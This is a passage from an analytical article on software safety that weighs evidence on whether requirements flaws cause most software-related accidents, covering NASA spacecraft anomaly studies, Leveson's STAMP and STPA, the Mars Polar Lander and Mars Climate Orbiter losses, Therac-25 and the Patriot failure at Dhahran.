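| Use of an existing emergency command | 1 |
| Fix not carried out, because of cost and schedule | 1 |
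| Not yet classified | 5 |

Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that changes to requirements after launch were "rarely due to previous requirements having been incorrect". In this sample none were, as all eleven changes added a new requirement.

A missing requirement is a requirements flaw too, and Lutz and Mikulski say that incomplete requirements did cause bad things to happen, so this is not evidence that problems in flight rarely come from requirements flaws. They were surprised to find only omissions, with no errors in the requirements engineers had written.

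Seven of the eleven new requirements dealt with rare events. In one case, both redundant units failed, which overfilled a message queue and restarted the computer. In another, the software requested data just as they became unavailable, and its components fell out of sync. An unexpected debris cloud interfered with one craft's ability to determine its position. A more complete set of requirements would have covered such events, but only if someone had anticipated them.

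The other four new requirements compensated for hardware problems. One craft's damaged solar panel couldn't deploy as planned, so engineers added a capability to the software. On another, an antenna caused noise in nearby sensors, and the false readings kept resetting some components, so engineers changed the software to allow for the noise. It is debatable whether a requirement was "missing" before the solar panel was damaged. Missing requirements account for 7 of the 44 software reports (16%) if only the rare events are counted, and 11 (25%) if the hardware cases are included.

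Either way, fixes to code alone were more common than new requirements, which seems to contradict the study of Voyager and Galileo. But some of those fixes adjusted a timeout, and Lutz had earlier traced wrong limits mainly to missed or misunderstood requirements. The later classification would record such a fix only as a changed number in the code.

Lutz and Mikulski also suggest a more encouraging explanation. Testing on the earlier spacecraft revealed many errors in requirements and interfaces, but few appeared in flight, so testing may be removing most of them. This is plausible, but the two samples come from largely different spacecraft, and the studies classified them differently.

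Lutz and Mikulski were less hopeful about removing the rest. The missing requirements involved subtle or unexpected combinations of events, and they could not see how to adjust requirements work during development to prevent such gaps. They recommend thorough hazard analysis and contingency planning. Even if a project decides not to build a response to an unlikely failure, a written study of it will help engineers who later have to change the software from the ground.

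### Requirements that people discovered late

In their next study, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski widened the search to every report in which people learned something about the requirements, whatever they then fixed. They compared the 189 flight reports with 326 reports from the testing of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, which launched in 2003. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, extended the comparison to 463 testing reports, for eight projects in all.

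| What people learned, and what they changed | Testing, 463 reports | Flight, 189 critical reports |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement was missing; they changed the software | 46 | 11 |
| A requirement was missing; they changed the operating procedures | 3 | 7 |
| They had misunderstood a requirement; they improved the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| They had misunderstood a requirement; they changed nothing | 26 | 4 |
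| Total | 80 (17%) | 25 (13%) |

The two totals are not directly comparable, because the testing reports cover every severity and the flight reports cover only critical anomalies. But they do show that after building these systems, and even after launch, engineers were still learning what the systems had to do.

In testing, the missing requirements that were fixed in software mostly involved timing or start-up, where one component depended on another in a way that nobody had noticed. For example, one component had to wait until a motor finished its first move.

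Operators dealt with some missing requirements by changing their procedures. In one case, two streams of data caused a problem when they arrived together, so operators adopted a rule to send one at a time. In another, a craft carried out a manoeuvre twice because operators had loaded new software into a part of memory that was in use. They added a procedure to prevent a repeat.

Some misunderstandings led to better documentation. In one case, testers expected some heaters to stay off when the software changed modes. A requirement on another component affected the heaters during this change, but the testers' design document did not explain it.

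Some misunderstandings led to no change. A tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected it to reject them. The commands ran when the unit restarted, as the specification required. On one craft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it.

Because the software worked correctly in the cases of misunderstanding, an ordinary count of software faults would leave out these 31 testing reports. Lutz and Mikulski argue that they are still valuable warnings, because behaviour that surprises testers may also surprise an operator, who could then send a harmful command to a spacecraft that is working correctly. In all four flight cases where the projects changed nothing, the reports included a note that the same confusion could arise on future spacecraft.

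After launch, engineers were also more likely to handle a new requirement with a procedure instead of software. They did so for 3 of the 49 new requirements discovered in testing and 7 of the 18 discovered in flight, presumably because altering the software of a distant spacecraft is risky and expensive. But a procedure works only if people follow it every time, and several of the flight anomalies occurred because they had not. Many people also leave the project during a seven-year journey to Saturn. Lutz and Mikulski therefore recommend putting new requirements into the software when the consequences of a mistake would be severe.

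Lutz and Mikulski seem to have classified one anomaly differently in different papers. A program had crashed and lost the commands still waiting to run, and the operators wrote a procedure to recover them. The 2002 paper mentions such a case among six flight-software problems that they judged not to involve the software's requirements. The later papers describe what appears to be the same case as the discovery of a new requirement. Both descriptions are defensible, since the operators needed something new but the software did not have to provide it. With only 25 flight cases in total, a few such decisions would noticeably change the result.

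### What each study counted

The percentages in the table have different denominators (recalls, deaths or anomaly reports), so averaging them would be meaningless. A faulty pacemaker program leads to one recall however many patients have the device. A single crash may add more than a hundred deaths to a count, while an anomaly report may record unexpected behavior that caused no harm.

| Study | What the researchers counted | How they sorted it | Result for requirements |
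|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz, 1993 | 387 software errors from the testing of two spacecraft, 209 of them safety-related | Program fault, human error, process flaw | The main source of safety-related errors |
| MacKenzie | Accidental deaths related to computers | Physical cause, software error, human-computer interaction | No separate category |
| HSE | 34 incidents with industrial control systems | Phase in which the primary cause arose | 44% (inadequate specification) |
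| Wallace and Kuhn | 342 recalls of medical devices | Kind of fault at the point of failure | At least 4% |
| Lutz and Mikulski, flight software | 44 critical anomalies on seven spacecraft | What engineers fixed | 25% (new requirements) |
| Lutz and Mikulski, late discoveries | 463 anomalies in testing and 189 critical ones in flight | What people learned and what they changed | 17% in testing, 13% in flight |

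## The spacecraft losses of 1996 to 1999 and Leveson's explanation

Investigating a single loss can show more than counting incidents, because investigators can recover the documents and check which one was wrong and whether the software followed it. Five space missions that went wrong between June 1996 and December 1999 can be examined this way. Leveson examined all five in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* and concluded that in every case, except perhaps one, the software did what its designers required and the requirements were wrong. The evidence supports her conclusion for the Ariane 5 rocket and, with a qualification, for Mars Polar Lander, but not for Mars Climate Orbiter.

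| Mission | Date of loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, first flight | 4 June 1996 | The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded |
| SOHO, a solar observatory | 25 June 1998 | Controllers lost contact for four months |
| Titan IV carrying a Milstar satellite | 30 April 1999 | The upper stage lost control and left the satellite in a uselessly low orbit |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 23 September 1999 | The spacecraft flew too low into the Martian atmosphere |
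| Mars Polar Lander | 3 December 1999 | Controllers never heard from it after its descent began |

Leveson studied these cases for a project on accident models, as part of a look at aerospace accidents involving software. She gives no rule for choosing them and doesn't say how many similar losses she left out. The five cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built both Mars spacecraft under one tightly funded project and also developed and tested flight software for the Titan's upper stage. A weakness in how the company worked could therefore appear in three of the five cases.

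A sample like this can show how a type of accident happens, but not how common it is. Leveson still claims more broadly, much as she had in 1986, that almost all software-related aerospace accidents come from flawed requirements. The only count she cites in support is Lutz's study of Voyager and Galileo. She also complains that several investigation boards blamed the software without asking why its developers wrote it that way, so she had to fill some gaps from other sources.

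### Ariane 5 and SOHO

Ariane 5's inertial reference system, which calculated the rocket's orientation and movement, ran software reused from Ariane 4. One function aligned the system before launch and let the launch team quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and couldn't use the function, but engineers kept it for "commonality". It continued to run after liftoff, when its results were meaningless.

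The software stored a value for horizontal velocity in 16 bits, enough for whole numbers up to 32,767. The value always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after liftoff the number was too large. The designers had chosen to have the computer shut itself down after this type of error because they were thinking of random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup is sensible. But the backup received the same input and shut down too, leaving the rocket without guidance.

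The specification for the inertial reference system was faulty because it contained no data on Ariane 5's trajectory. The programme's partners had agreed to leave the data out, and the investigators did not explain why. In the notation of the world and the machine, the software still satisfied its specification (S), but the new rocket had made some of the assumptions about the world (W) false.

Leveson partly agrees that a competent programmer would have checked whether the number fitted, since the programming language made such checks easy. But a spacecraft computer has limited power and its programmers can't check everything, so somebody has to work out which values need protection. Without the trajectory, reviewers had no figure suggesting that this value needed it. The engineers also tested with Ariane 4's trajectory, so the tests relied on the same assumption.

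SOHO's loss began with changes to the command sequences that controllers sent from the ground. The controllers wanted to cut costs, spare the gyroscopes (which measure rotation) and lose less observing time. One sequence stopped a gyroscope called Gyro A. The person who modified the sequence left out a command to turn an automatic function back on, because he didn't know that stopping Gyro A made the command necessary. Colleagues had passed on this information, but only by email.

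The spacecraft carried out the commands it received, and the procedure was wrong because its author did not know a fact about the hardware. SOHO fits Leveson's description to that extent. But the controllers also made mistakes while recovering from the emergency mode that followed, and switched off a gyroscope that they wrongly thought was the faulty one. The accident was therefore as much a failure of operation as of requirements.

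The review of the new sequences was weak. The controllers relied heavily on two representatives of the European Space Agency and the manufacturer, who knew the spacecraft well, but neither could read the language of the commands. The controllers tested the procedures on a simulator that nobody had kept up to date with the software on board, so a successful test was little evidence that the procedures would work on the spacecraft.

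### Mars Polar Lander's last forty metres

Mars Polar Lander had to slow from 6,900 metres per second to walking pace in about five minutes, without help from Earth. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), published less than a month before the landing, gives the planned heights and speeds below. The account of the failure comes from Leveson.

1. The parachute opens at 8,800 metres, and the lander drops its heat shield at 7,500 metres.
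2. While the lander is still hanging from the parachute, its three legs unfold. A magnetic sensor on each leg is supposed to signal contact with the ground, but these sensors characteristically give a brief false signal when the legs unfold. The software is already reading them, and it records a touchdown.
3. At about 1,300 metres, falling at 80 metres per second, the lander separates from the parachute and starts its descent engines.
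4. At 40 metres, the software begins to use the touchdown data. It already has a touchdown on record, so it shuts the engines down.
5. The lander falls the rest of the way and hits the ground at 22 metres per second. The plan was 2.5.

On Mars, where gravity is about 3.7 m/s², an object dropped from rest at 40 metres lands at about 17 metres per second. To hit the ground at 22 metres per second, the lander must still have been descending at about 14 metres per second when its engines stopped at that height. It would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later.

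The threshold was set at 40 metres because the landing radar worked only down to about that height, according to the avionics review in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*. Below it, the lander had no radar measurement of its distance from the ground, so the leg sensors mattered most.

A reviewer who took the lander's functions one at a time could have approved each of them.

| Function | What the reviewer would ask | Why it passes |
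|---|---|---|
| Leg deployment | Do the legs unfold before landing? | They unfold under the parachute, with time to spare |
| Touchdown sensors | Do they signal contact with the ground? | They do; the false signal comes much earlier and is brief |
| Early reading of the sensors | Does this avoid a sudden jump in the computer's workload? | It does, which is why the designers chose it |
| Height threshold | Does the software wait until 40 metres before acting on the sensors? | It waits |
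| Engine cut-off | Do the engines stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown? | They stop promptly once the software has a touchdown signal |

The last requirement was sensible, because engines that keep firing after touchdown can tip the lander over, but it left the software little time to confirm that a signal was real. The false signal would have done no harm if the software had started reading the sensors at 40 metres or had discarded any earlier readings.

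Leveson reports that apparently nobody at the reviews of the engine-control software knew about the false signals. Other engineers knew about them from sensor tests, but the information didn't reach everyone who needed it.

Whether Mars Polar Lander's software followed its specification depends on which document counts as the specification. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson counts the lander among the accidents in which every component met its specified requirements. But investigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, wrote in their *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". According to an account in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the project required the flight software to ignore the false signals. The trade press attributed the loss to "missing computer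 code", as in Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000).

These descriptions are compatible because the project had requirements at two levels. The spacecraft requirements called for protection against a premature touchdown signal but didn't mention the brief signals that made this protection necessary. The software requirements, which the programmers worked from, didn't describe those signals either. The program therefore met the software requirements but not the intent of the spacecraft requirements, and checking the code against the software requirements would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the two documents might have revealed the gap, especially if the spacecraft requirements had included the reasons for the protection. JPL's board thought that a designer or reviewer who knew those reasons might have noticed it.

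Testing also missed the problem. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) records that neither the software requirements nor any test plan called for a check that brief false signals would do no harm. The engineers ran a full test of leg deployment, found wiring errors, and didn't repeat the test after correcting them. According to JPL, they also never tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration.

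This account is a reconstruction. To save money, the project had decided not to transmit data during the descent, so no measurement from the lander confirms that its engines stopped early. JPL's board had "little doubt" about the cause, but SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other plausible explanations, including a landing site that the craft couldn't survive and a parachute that came down on top of it. Whatever caused the loss, the software flaw existed and would have endangered any landing with that design.

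### Mars Climate Orbiter and Titan

Mars Climate Orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels, and periodically fired small thrusters to let the wheels slow down. Each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so navigators on Earth needed to know the size of the push. A program on the ground calculated it and wrote it to a file.

The project's interface specification required the file to be in newton-seconds, the metric unit for force multiplied by time, but the program wrote it in pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. The program on board the spacecraft did the same calculation in the correct units.

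The firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The spacecraft had a lopsided solar array, so pressure from sunlight kept turning it. Engineers had planned a daily flip to cancel the effect, then dropped it without telling the navigators. The small errors added up over nine months. The navigators were aiming to pass 226 kilometres above Mars, but the later reconstruction put the closest approach at 57 kilometres, below the minimum of about 80 that the spacecraft could survive.

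NASA's investigation board on the Mars Climate Orbiter loss found that a written specification required newton-seconds and "was not followed". The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team likewise described metric as the specified unit. People often describe the loss as a misunderstanding between two teams with different habits, which makes the teams sound equally right. An early public statement, JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, also described it that way, with one team using English units and the other metric.

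Leveson cites one source that disagrees with the board, an article by James Oberg in *IEEE Spectrum*, which claims that JPL never specified the units. She also cites the developers, who agreed that the specification required metric units even though they had the most to gain from Oberg's version. The evidence clearly favors the board's account.

According to the developers' account, the error arose when they reused a program from an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. Its thruster equation correctly included the factor of 4.45, but the number was buried in the equation and no comment explained it. The new orbiter had thrusters of a different size, so the developers replaced the equation with one from the manufacturer, which was in English units, and removed the conversion in the process.

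In testing, the developers compared the program's output with results calculated by hand. The hand calculation contained the same mistake, so the two agreed. NASA (2009) later concluded that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the interface specification properly. The specification stated the required unit, so comparing the file directly with it should have exposed the error.

This is an interface flaw, but the software also departed from a correct written specification, so the flaw is closer to a coding fault than to a missing requirement. The loss therefore supports Lutz's finding that interfaces are dangerous but contradicts the claim that the software operated exactly as specified. People who cite these accidents often treat the two claims as the same.

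NASA's investigators didn't think the units error alone explained the loss either. The navigators had seen odd results within a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, but they discussed them by email instead of filing a formal report. An official quoted in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* blamed the loss on the failure of NASA's systems engineering and checks to detect the error. That is a fair account of why the error went uncorrected, but it doesn't make the error a requirements flaw.

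The Titan loss, Leveson's one possible exception, resulted from a data-entry fault. The rocket's upper stage filtered its measurements of roll, or rotation around its long axis. An engineer entered the wrong constant for the filter, which reduced the measured roll rate to zero. The stage lost control of its roll and then of its other movements, and used up its thruster fuel trying to correct them. The program applied the constant it was given, but the designers had specified a different one. The manufacturer had found early on that the filter was unnecessary but kept it for "consistency".

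Several people could have caught the mistake, but none compared the constant on the rocket with the intended value. The company doing independent verification tested the software with default constants. The quality assurance staff checked that the form listing the constants had all the right signatures.

A sign of the problem appeared on the launch pad. The rocket was turning with the Earth, so the software should have registered a small rotation, but it reported zero. An engineer noticed, left a voicemail for colleagues in Denver and emailed her supervisor. The supervisor and the Denver engineers spoke by phone, but he couldn't find her email during the call, and nobody in Denver spoke to her directly before the launch.

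So at least two of the five losses involved a departure from something engineers had specified correctly. Leveson's stronger argument is about the organisations. The Titan programme office had halved its support for monitoring software development since 1994 because it regarded the software as mature. On the Mars projects, many of the developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and JPL's board found that many key technical areas were staffed by only one person. Such conditions make both requirements flaws and typing errors more likely to go undetected, so they don't show which kind is more common.

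### Reliability, safety and control

Leveson's explanation starts from the difference between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a component will behave as its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but they can't determine its safety there, because that depends on what the valve is connected to and what happens when it opens.

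Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* gives the example of an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

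Every component worked, and a more reliable computer would still have frozen the controls. A second computer would not have helped either, as Ariane 5's backup shows. Extra equipment can also add problems. When NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem in flight came from the system that managed the two versions.

This is why Leveson calls safety an emergent property, one that belongs to the whole system and that nobody can find by examining its parts separately. In a paper cited earlier, she compares it to the shape of an apple, which depends on the apple's cells but makes no sense as a property of a single cell. She thinks it is similarly misguided to give software a safety rating without knowing what it will control.

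She also objects to explaining accidents as chains of events, because the choice of links is partly arbitrary. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. A pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer. The chart identified Rozo by that letter, but the computer used it for another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for this step, among them haste by the crew, the mismatch between chart and computer, gaps in the airline's training, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. All are plausible, and an investigator who must record a single cause will leave out six. The same problem affects counts of requirements flaws, as Bowell and colleagues had already warned.

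Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Its basic element is the constraint, a condition that the system must maintain, such as keeping the power off whenever the door to a high-voltage supply is open. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint because a part breaks, something outside disturbs the system, or working parts interact badly. For the lander, the constraint was to keep the rate of descent within safe limits until touchdown.

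To enforce a constraint, a controller needs feedback and a usable picture of the thing it is controlling, which Leveson calls a process model. The controller can be a person or a program, and a program's process model may be just a few stored values. Mars Polar Lander stored a value for whether it had touched down. That value was wrong by the time the lander had descended to 40 metres, so the program's logic produced a disastrous command even though it worked properly from then on.

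Leveson applies the same questions at each level of control, including to managers, who set schedules and staffing for engineers, and regulators, who set rules for companies. For the lander, an analyst would ask why the software didn't prevent an early cut-off, why the reviews didn't find the gap, and why the project had so few people to do the reviews.

STAMP is broad enough to describe any accident. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed to contain hot gas. Leveson describes this as inadequate control of the gas, although it looks like an ordinary component failure. The five spacecraft losses also fit the model, including Titan's, which involved a mistyped constant. Because any accident would fit, their fit is not evidence that requirements flaws are more common than coding faults. A better test of the model is whether engineers who use it find dangers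 they would otherwise miss.

Leveson developed the model further in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and returned to the argument in a 2020 column for *Communications of the ACM*, "Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?" The column discusses misconceptions, such as the belief that reliable software must be safe or that testing and formal verification can establish safety.

### STPA and the command to stop the engines

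The book also describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method based on STAMP that researchers have since tried on AI agents. Analysts first identify the losses that people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. For the lander, the loss is the destruction of the spacecraft, and one such condition is reaching the ground too fast. The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives. The lander's descent software commands the engines and receives data from the radar and the leg sensors.

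The next step is to take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson gives four ways.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the lander |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | The software never stops the engines after touchdown, and the lander tips over |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The software stops the engines while the lander is still above the ground |
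| The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software stops the engines more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown |
| The controller stops a continuing command too soon or applies it too long | The software ends a braking burn before the lander has slowed enough |

The fourth kind applies only to commands that last for some time, so its example is a burn rather than the cut-off. The kinds can overlap. For example, a command to stop the engines at 40 metres creates a hazard and is also given too early. It doesn't much matter which row the analysts put it in, as long as they write it down.

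Each unsafe action becomes a constraint on the software, such as "the software must not stop the descent engines before the lander is on the ground". Leveson thinks ordinary specifications contain too few such constraints. They describe what software should do in normal conditions, and some standards even forbid requirements about what it must not do.

Finally, the analysts ask how each unsafe action could happen. One possibility is that the software stops the engines at 40 metres because it has recorded a touchdown while the lander is still in the air. The analysts would then ask what besides landing could make a leg sensor signal contact, and when. An engineer who had tested the sensors could have answered immediately. STPA can't supply that knowledge, but it gives the analysts a reason to ask for it.

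Leveson contrasts this with the hazard list in JPL's report on the loss. The list has specific hazards for the hardware in each phase of the descent, but only one for the software, that it "fails to execute properly". The lander's software did execute properly. A designer can't work from "fails to execute properly", but would have known what to prevent if the entry had been "software prematurely shuts down the descent engines".

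The lander illustrates the method well but is a poor test of it, because anyone who applies STPA now already knows the answer. An older method also appears to have found the same hazard in time. After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, JPL assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to look for anything that could go wrong with the landing. The experts built a fault tree that, according to JPL's own investigators, included a premature trigger of the touchdown sensor.

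The experts then considered how Lockheed Martin had dealt with that possibility. The company described the software's design and the tests it had done, which left them with no concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the landing. They had identified the right hazard and asked about the right software, but they relied on the company's description, which didn't match the actual program.

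## Objections to the finding, from 2006

By 2006, many software engineers considered it settled that most software-related accidents come from bad requirements. Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center questioned the reasoning behind that belief. They accept that requirements flaws contribute to accidents, but object to using them as a "catch-all" explanation. They collected no new statistics, so their paper relies on its logic and one detailed case. A separate objection comes from accidents and lawsuits in which the code itself was bad.

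### Hindsight

Johnson and Holloway point out that investigators can blame any accident on a missing requirement. After an accident, they know which condition mattered. They reason that the engineers would have handled it if they had known about it, so somebody must have failed to capture a requirement. Investigators could even describe the mistyped constant in the Titan rocket as a missing requirement to reject constants that reduce the roll rate to zero.

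The 2006 objections concern several related mistakes. Requirements work comes first in most projects, so an analyst who traces a fault back to that stage may mistake the earliest event for the root cause. If the accident report doesn't describe the requirements work, an analyst may infer that it was poor. Researchers who promote a technique also tend to claim that it would have prevented a famous accident, which is hard to test because anyone who applies the technique now already knows what to look for.

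Defenders of the finding can reply that some investigators had documents to go on, such as the Ariane 5 specification, which left out the rocket's trajectory. This suggests that investigators should call something a requirements flaw only if they can show that the documents of the time were wrong or incomplete, and that a competent programmer who followed them would have produced the same behaviour. Ariane 5 meets this stricter test, but Titan does not, because the designers had specified the right constant.

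Hindsight is less of a problem for Lutz's count, since testers found the errors she counted before they could do harm in flight. It may still affect her search for a process flaw behind each error.

### Beizer and Vinter

Second, Johnson and Holloway argue that the choice of categories determines the result. They compare two counts of bug reports. Boris Beizer's 1990 textbook on software testing covered more than 16,000 reports from large projects funded by the US government, and attributed 8% to requirements. Otto Vinter later built on Beizer's work in a study of more than 1,000 reports from seven embedded real-time projects, and attributed 24% to requirements.

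Johnson and Holloway doubt that government projects were so much better at requirements. They think the difference comes from the classification schemes, since Beizer used several dozen terms and Vinter used nine main categories.

This explanation is incomplete. Dividing a category into finer types doesn't change its total. The longer list would lower the share for requirements only if analysts used other categories for bugs that Vinter counted as requirements problems. That may have happened, but Johnson and Holloway didn't reclassify any reports to find out. The projects also differed. Developers of embedded software have more to misunderstand because their software has to work with equipment that other people designed.

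Vinter's own figures show more directly how much the category boundaries matter. His largest category was functionality, at 25%. A bug that makes a program do the wrong thing could reasonably go under either functionality or requirements, and merging the two would raise the requirements share to 49%.

Vinter also divided the requirements problems into misunderstandings (48%), changed requirements (27%), missing constraints (19%) and other problems (6%). Missing constraints, which a comparison with the requirements document can't reveal, made up only about 5% of all the reports.

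Defenders can answer, as with Perry and Stieg's count, that flaws of one kind can make up a small share of all bugs but a large share of the dangerous ones. Johnson and Holloway acknowledge that the two surveys had a different purpose from their own work on accidents. They also claim that analysts often classify the same event differently, but give no measurements. Having two people classify each report, as Lutz and Mikulski did, guards against one person's habits but not against habits they share. The objection remains because a percentage for requirements means little without evidence that another analyst would get a similar result.

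### The "over 90%" claim

The best-known percentage no longer comes with any definitions. Johnson and Holloway quote a 1998 analysis of Ariane 5 in which Peter Ladkin wrote that over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems are requirements errors. He credited "a JPL study that has become folklore" and tentatively named John Knight and Nancy Leveson, adding "I believe". Their best-known experiment had programmers write separate versions of a program from one specification, so it can't show how often requirements cause failures in use.

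The JPL study is presumably Lutz's, but the claim differs from her results in several ways.

| | The claim | What Lutz reported |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Failures | Errors found in testing, none of which caused an accident |
| Systems | Safety-critical systems in general | Two spacecraft from one laboratory |
| Cause | Requirements errors | Mostly unrecognised or misunderstood requirements, and poor communication about interfaces |
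| Share | Over 90% | Few safety-related errors were coding errors internal to one module |

The last row may be the source of the figure "over 90% requirements errors". If coding errors internal to one module were rare, then well over 90% of the safety-related errors were of other kinds. But those include interface faults and programs that violated a written requirement, so the figure is right only if all of these count as requirements errors. Reading it as a share of failures also requires counting errors that engineers caught as failures.

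Johnson and Holloway are right to call such statements sweeping generalisations. But the finding doesn't depend on the number, since its best support is Lutz's contrast between the dangerous errors and the other errors.

### Engine failures on the Boeing 717

In Johnson and Holloway's own case, a Boeing 717 was climbing after take-off near Launceston, Tasmania, on 4 October 2002 when fuel stopped flowing to its right engine. The crew had no warning but landed safely on the left engine.

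Each engine had an electronic controller with two channels, so that one could take over from the other. On this flight both channels of the right engine's controller had failed.

- *Channel A* had a memory fault. The unused parts of its memory were full of binary 1s, and some of these had turned into 0s. The computer regularly added up the contents of its memory and compared the result with a stored total. The totals no longer matched, so the channel shut down.
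- *Channel B* had cracked solder joints at five resistors, probably because the resistors and the circuit board expanded by different amounts as they warmed up.

The controller then cut the power to the fuel valve, and a spring closed it.

An analyst looking for a requirements flaw can find one in Channel A. The designers had filled the memory with 1s, which were more likely to flip than 0s, and the manufacturer later switched to 0s. But Channel B would have kept the engine running if its joints had held. Both channels used the same type of resistor pack, so heat could damage both. The software also didn't always alert maintenance staff to intermittent faults.

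Later events strengthen Johnson and Holloway's argument. Twenty days after the first failure, the left engine of the same aircraft lost power, even though the regulator had ordered daily reviews of the aircraft's fault codes. Six days later, an American crew reported a similar loss. Inspectors found cracked joints in both channels in each of these cases, so cracked joints may have been enough to stop an engine without the memory fault.

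The manufacturer changed how the resistors were attached and upgraded the software to warn of intermittent faults. None of the recommendations concerned the way engineers write requirements. To explain this, Johnson and Holloway suggest that investigators may be missing a chance to prevent similar failures in future products, or may sensibly accept that perfect requirements are impossible and concentrate on making existing systems safe.

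Defenders can reply that the finding was never about hardware failures such as cracked solder. They could also call the whole case a broken domain assumption, because the designers assumed the two channels wouldn't fail together. That description is accurate, but it illustrates Johnson and Holloway's concern. If every false belief is a requirements flaw, the category includes even bad solder, and the label doesn't help anyone decide whether to change the memory or the circuit board.

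The case can't show how common such accidents are. Johnson and Holloway say the case is typical of a larger class and give Ariane 5 as another example. The comparison is poor because none of Ariane 5's hardware had broken.

### Therac-25

Coding faults played a more direct part in the Therac-25 accidents. The machine treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays produced from the same beam, and a turntable placed the right equipment in the beam's path for each treatment. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* reports that six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Investigators tied specific software faults to three of these accidents, two in Tyler, Texas, and one in Yakima, Washington. They never established which faults caused the other three.

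The Tyler accidents depended on how fast the operator typed.

1. The operator entered X-rays by mistake and moved the cursor to the command line. The program took this to mean that she had finished.
2. The program began setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator went back, changed the entry to electrons and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were up.
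4. The program missed the change. It was supposed to watch for edits while it set the magnets, but it cleared the flag that told it to do so after the first delay.
5. Another part of the program did read the new entry, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the program had no check for this mismatch. Engineers at the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce the fault at first because they typed too slowly. AECL later reproduced it and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

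In the Yakima accident, the program repeatedly added one to a counter while the machine was getting ready, and checked the turntable whenever the counter wasn't zero. The counter occupied a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at just that moment. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. AECL repaired the program by having it store a fixed nonzero value instead of counting.

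Someone could object that these weren't coding faults, because AECL had written down very little about what the code should do. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained about the lack of software specifications. But skipping a safety check on every 256th pass was still a coding fault, because nobody could have wanted the program to do that.

The Therac-20, an earlier machine, had the same editing fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students were practising on it. The students made many corrections, some of which triggered the fault. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these circuits in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming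 errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

The comparison between the two machines shows that the overdoses at Tyler required both the coding fault and the missing hardware interlock. Leveson and Turner consider the particular coding error less important than the unsafe design. Their argument is good because correcting the editing fault alone would have left the counter fault at Yakima in place. The FDA eventually insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable, partly because its staff didn't expect to find every software fault.

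Even so, correct code would have prevented these overdoses in the machine as AECL built it. The accidents are a clear exception to the claim that software involved in accidents does what its specification requires. Defenders who apply the claim to most accidents rather than all can accept this exception, but they cannot also conclude that coding faults are harmless.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a small error in the system's timekeeping.

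The Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second from when it was switched on. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count to seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the result was slightly off, and the error grew as the count rose.

| Hours since start | Error in time (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
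| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
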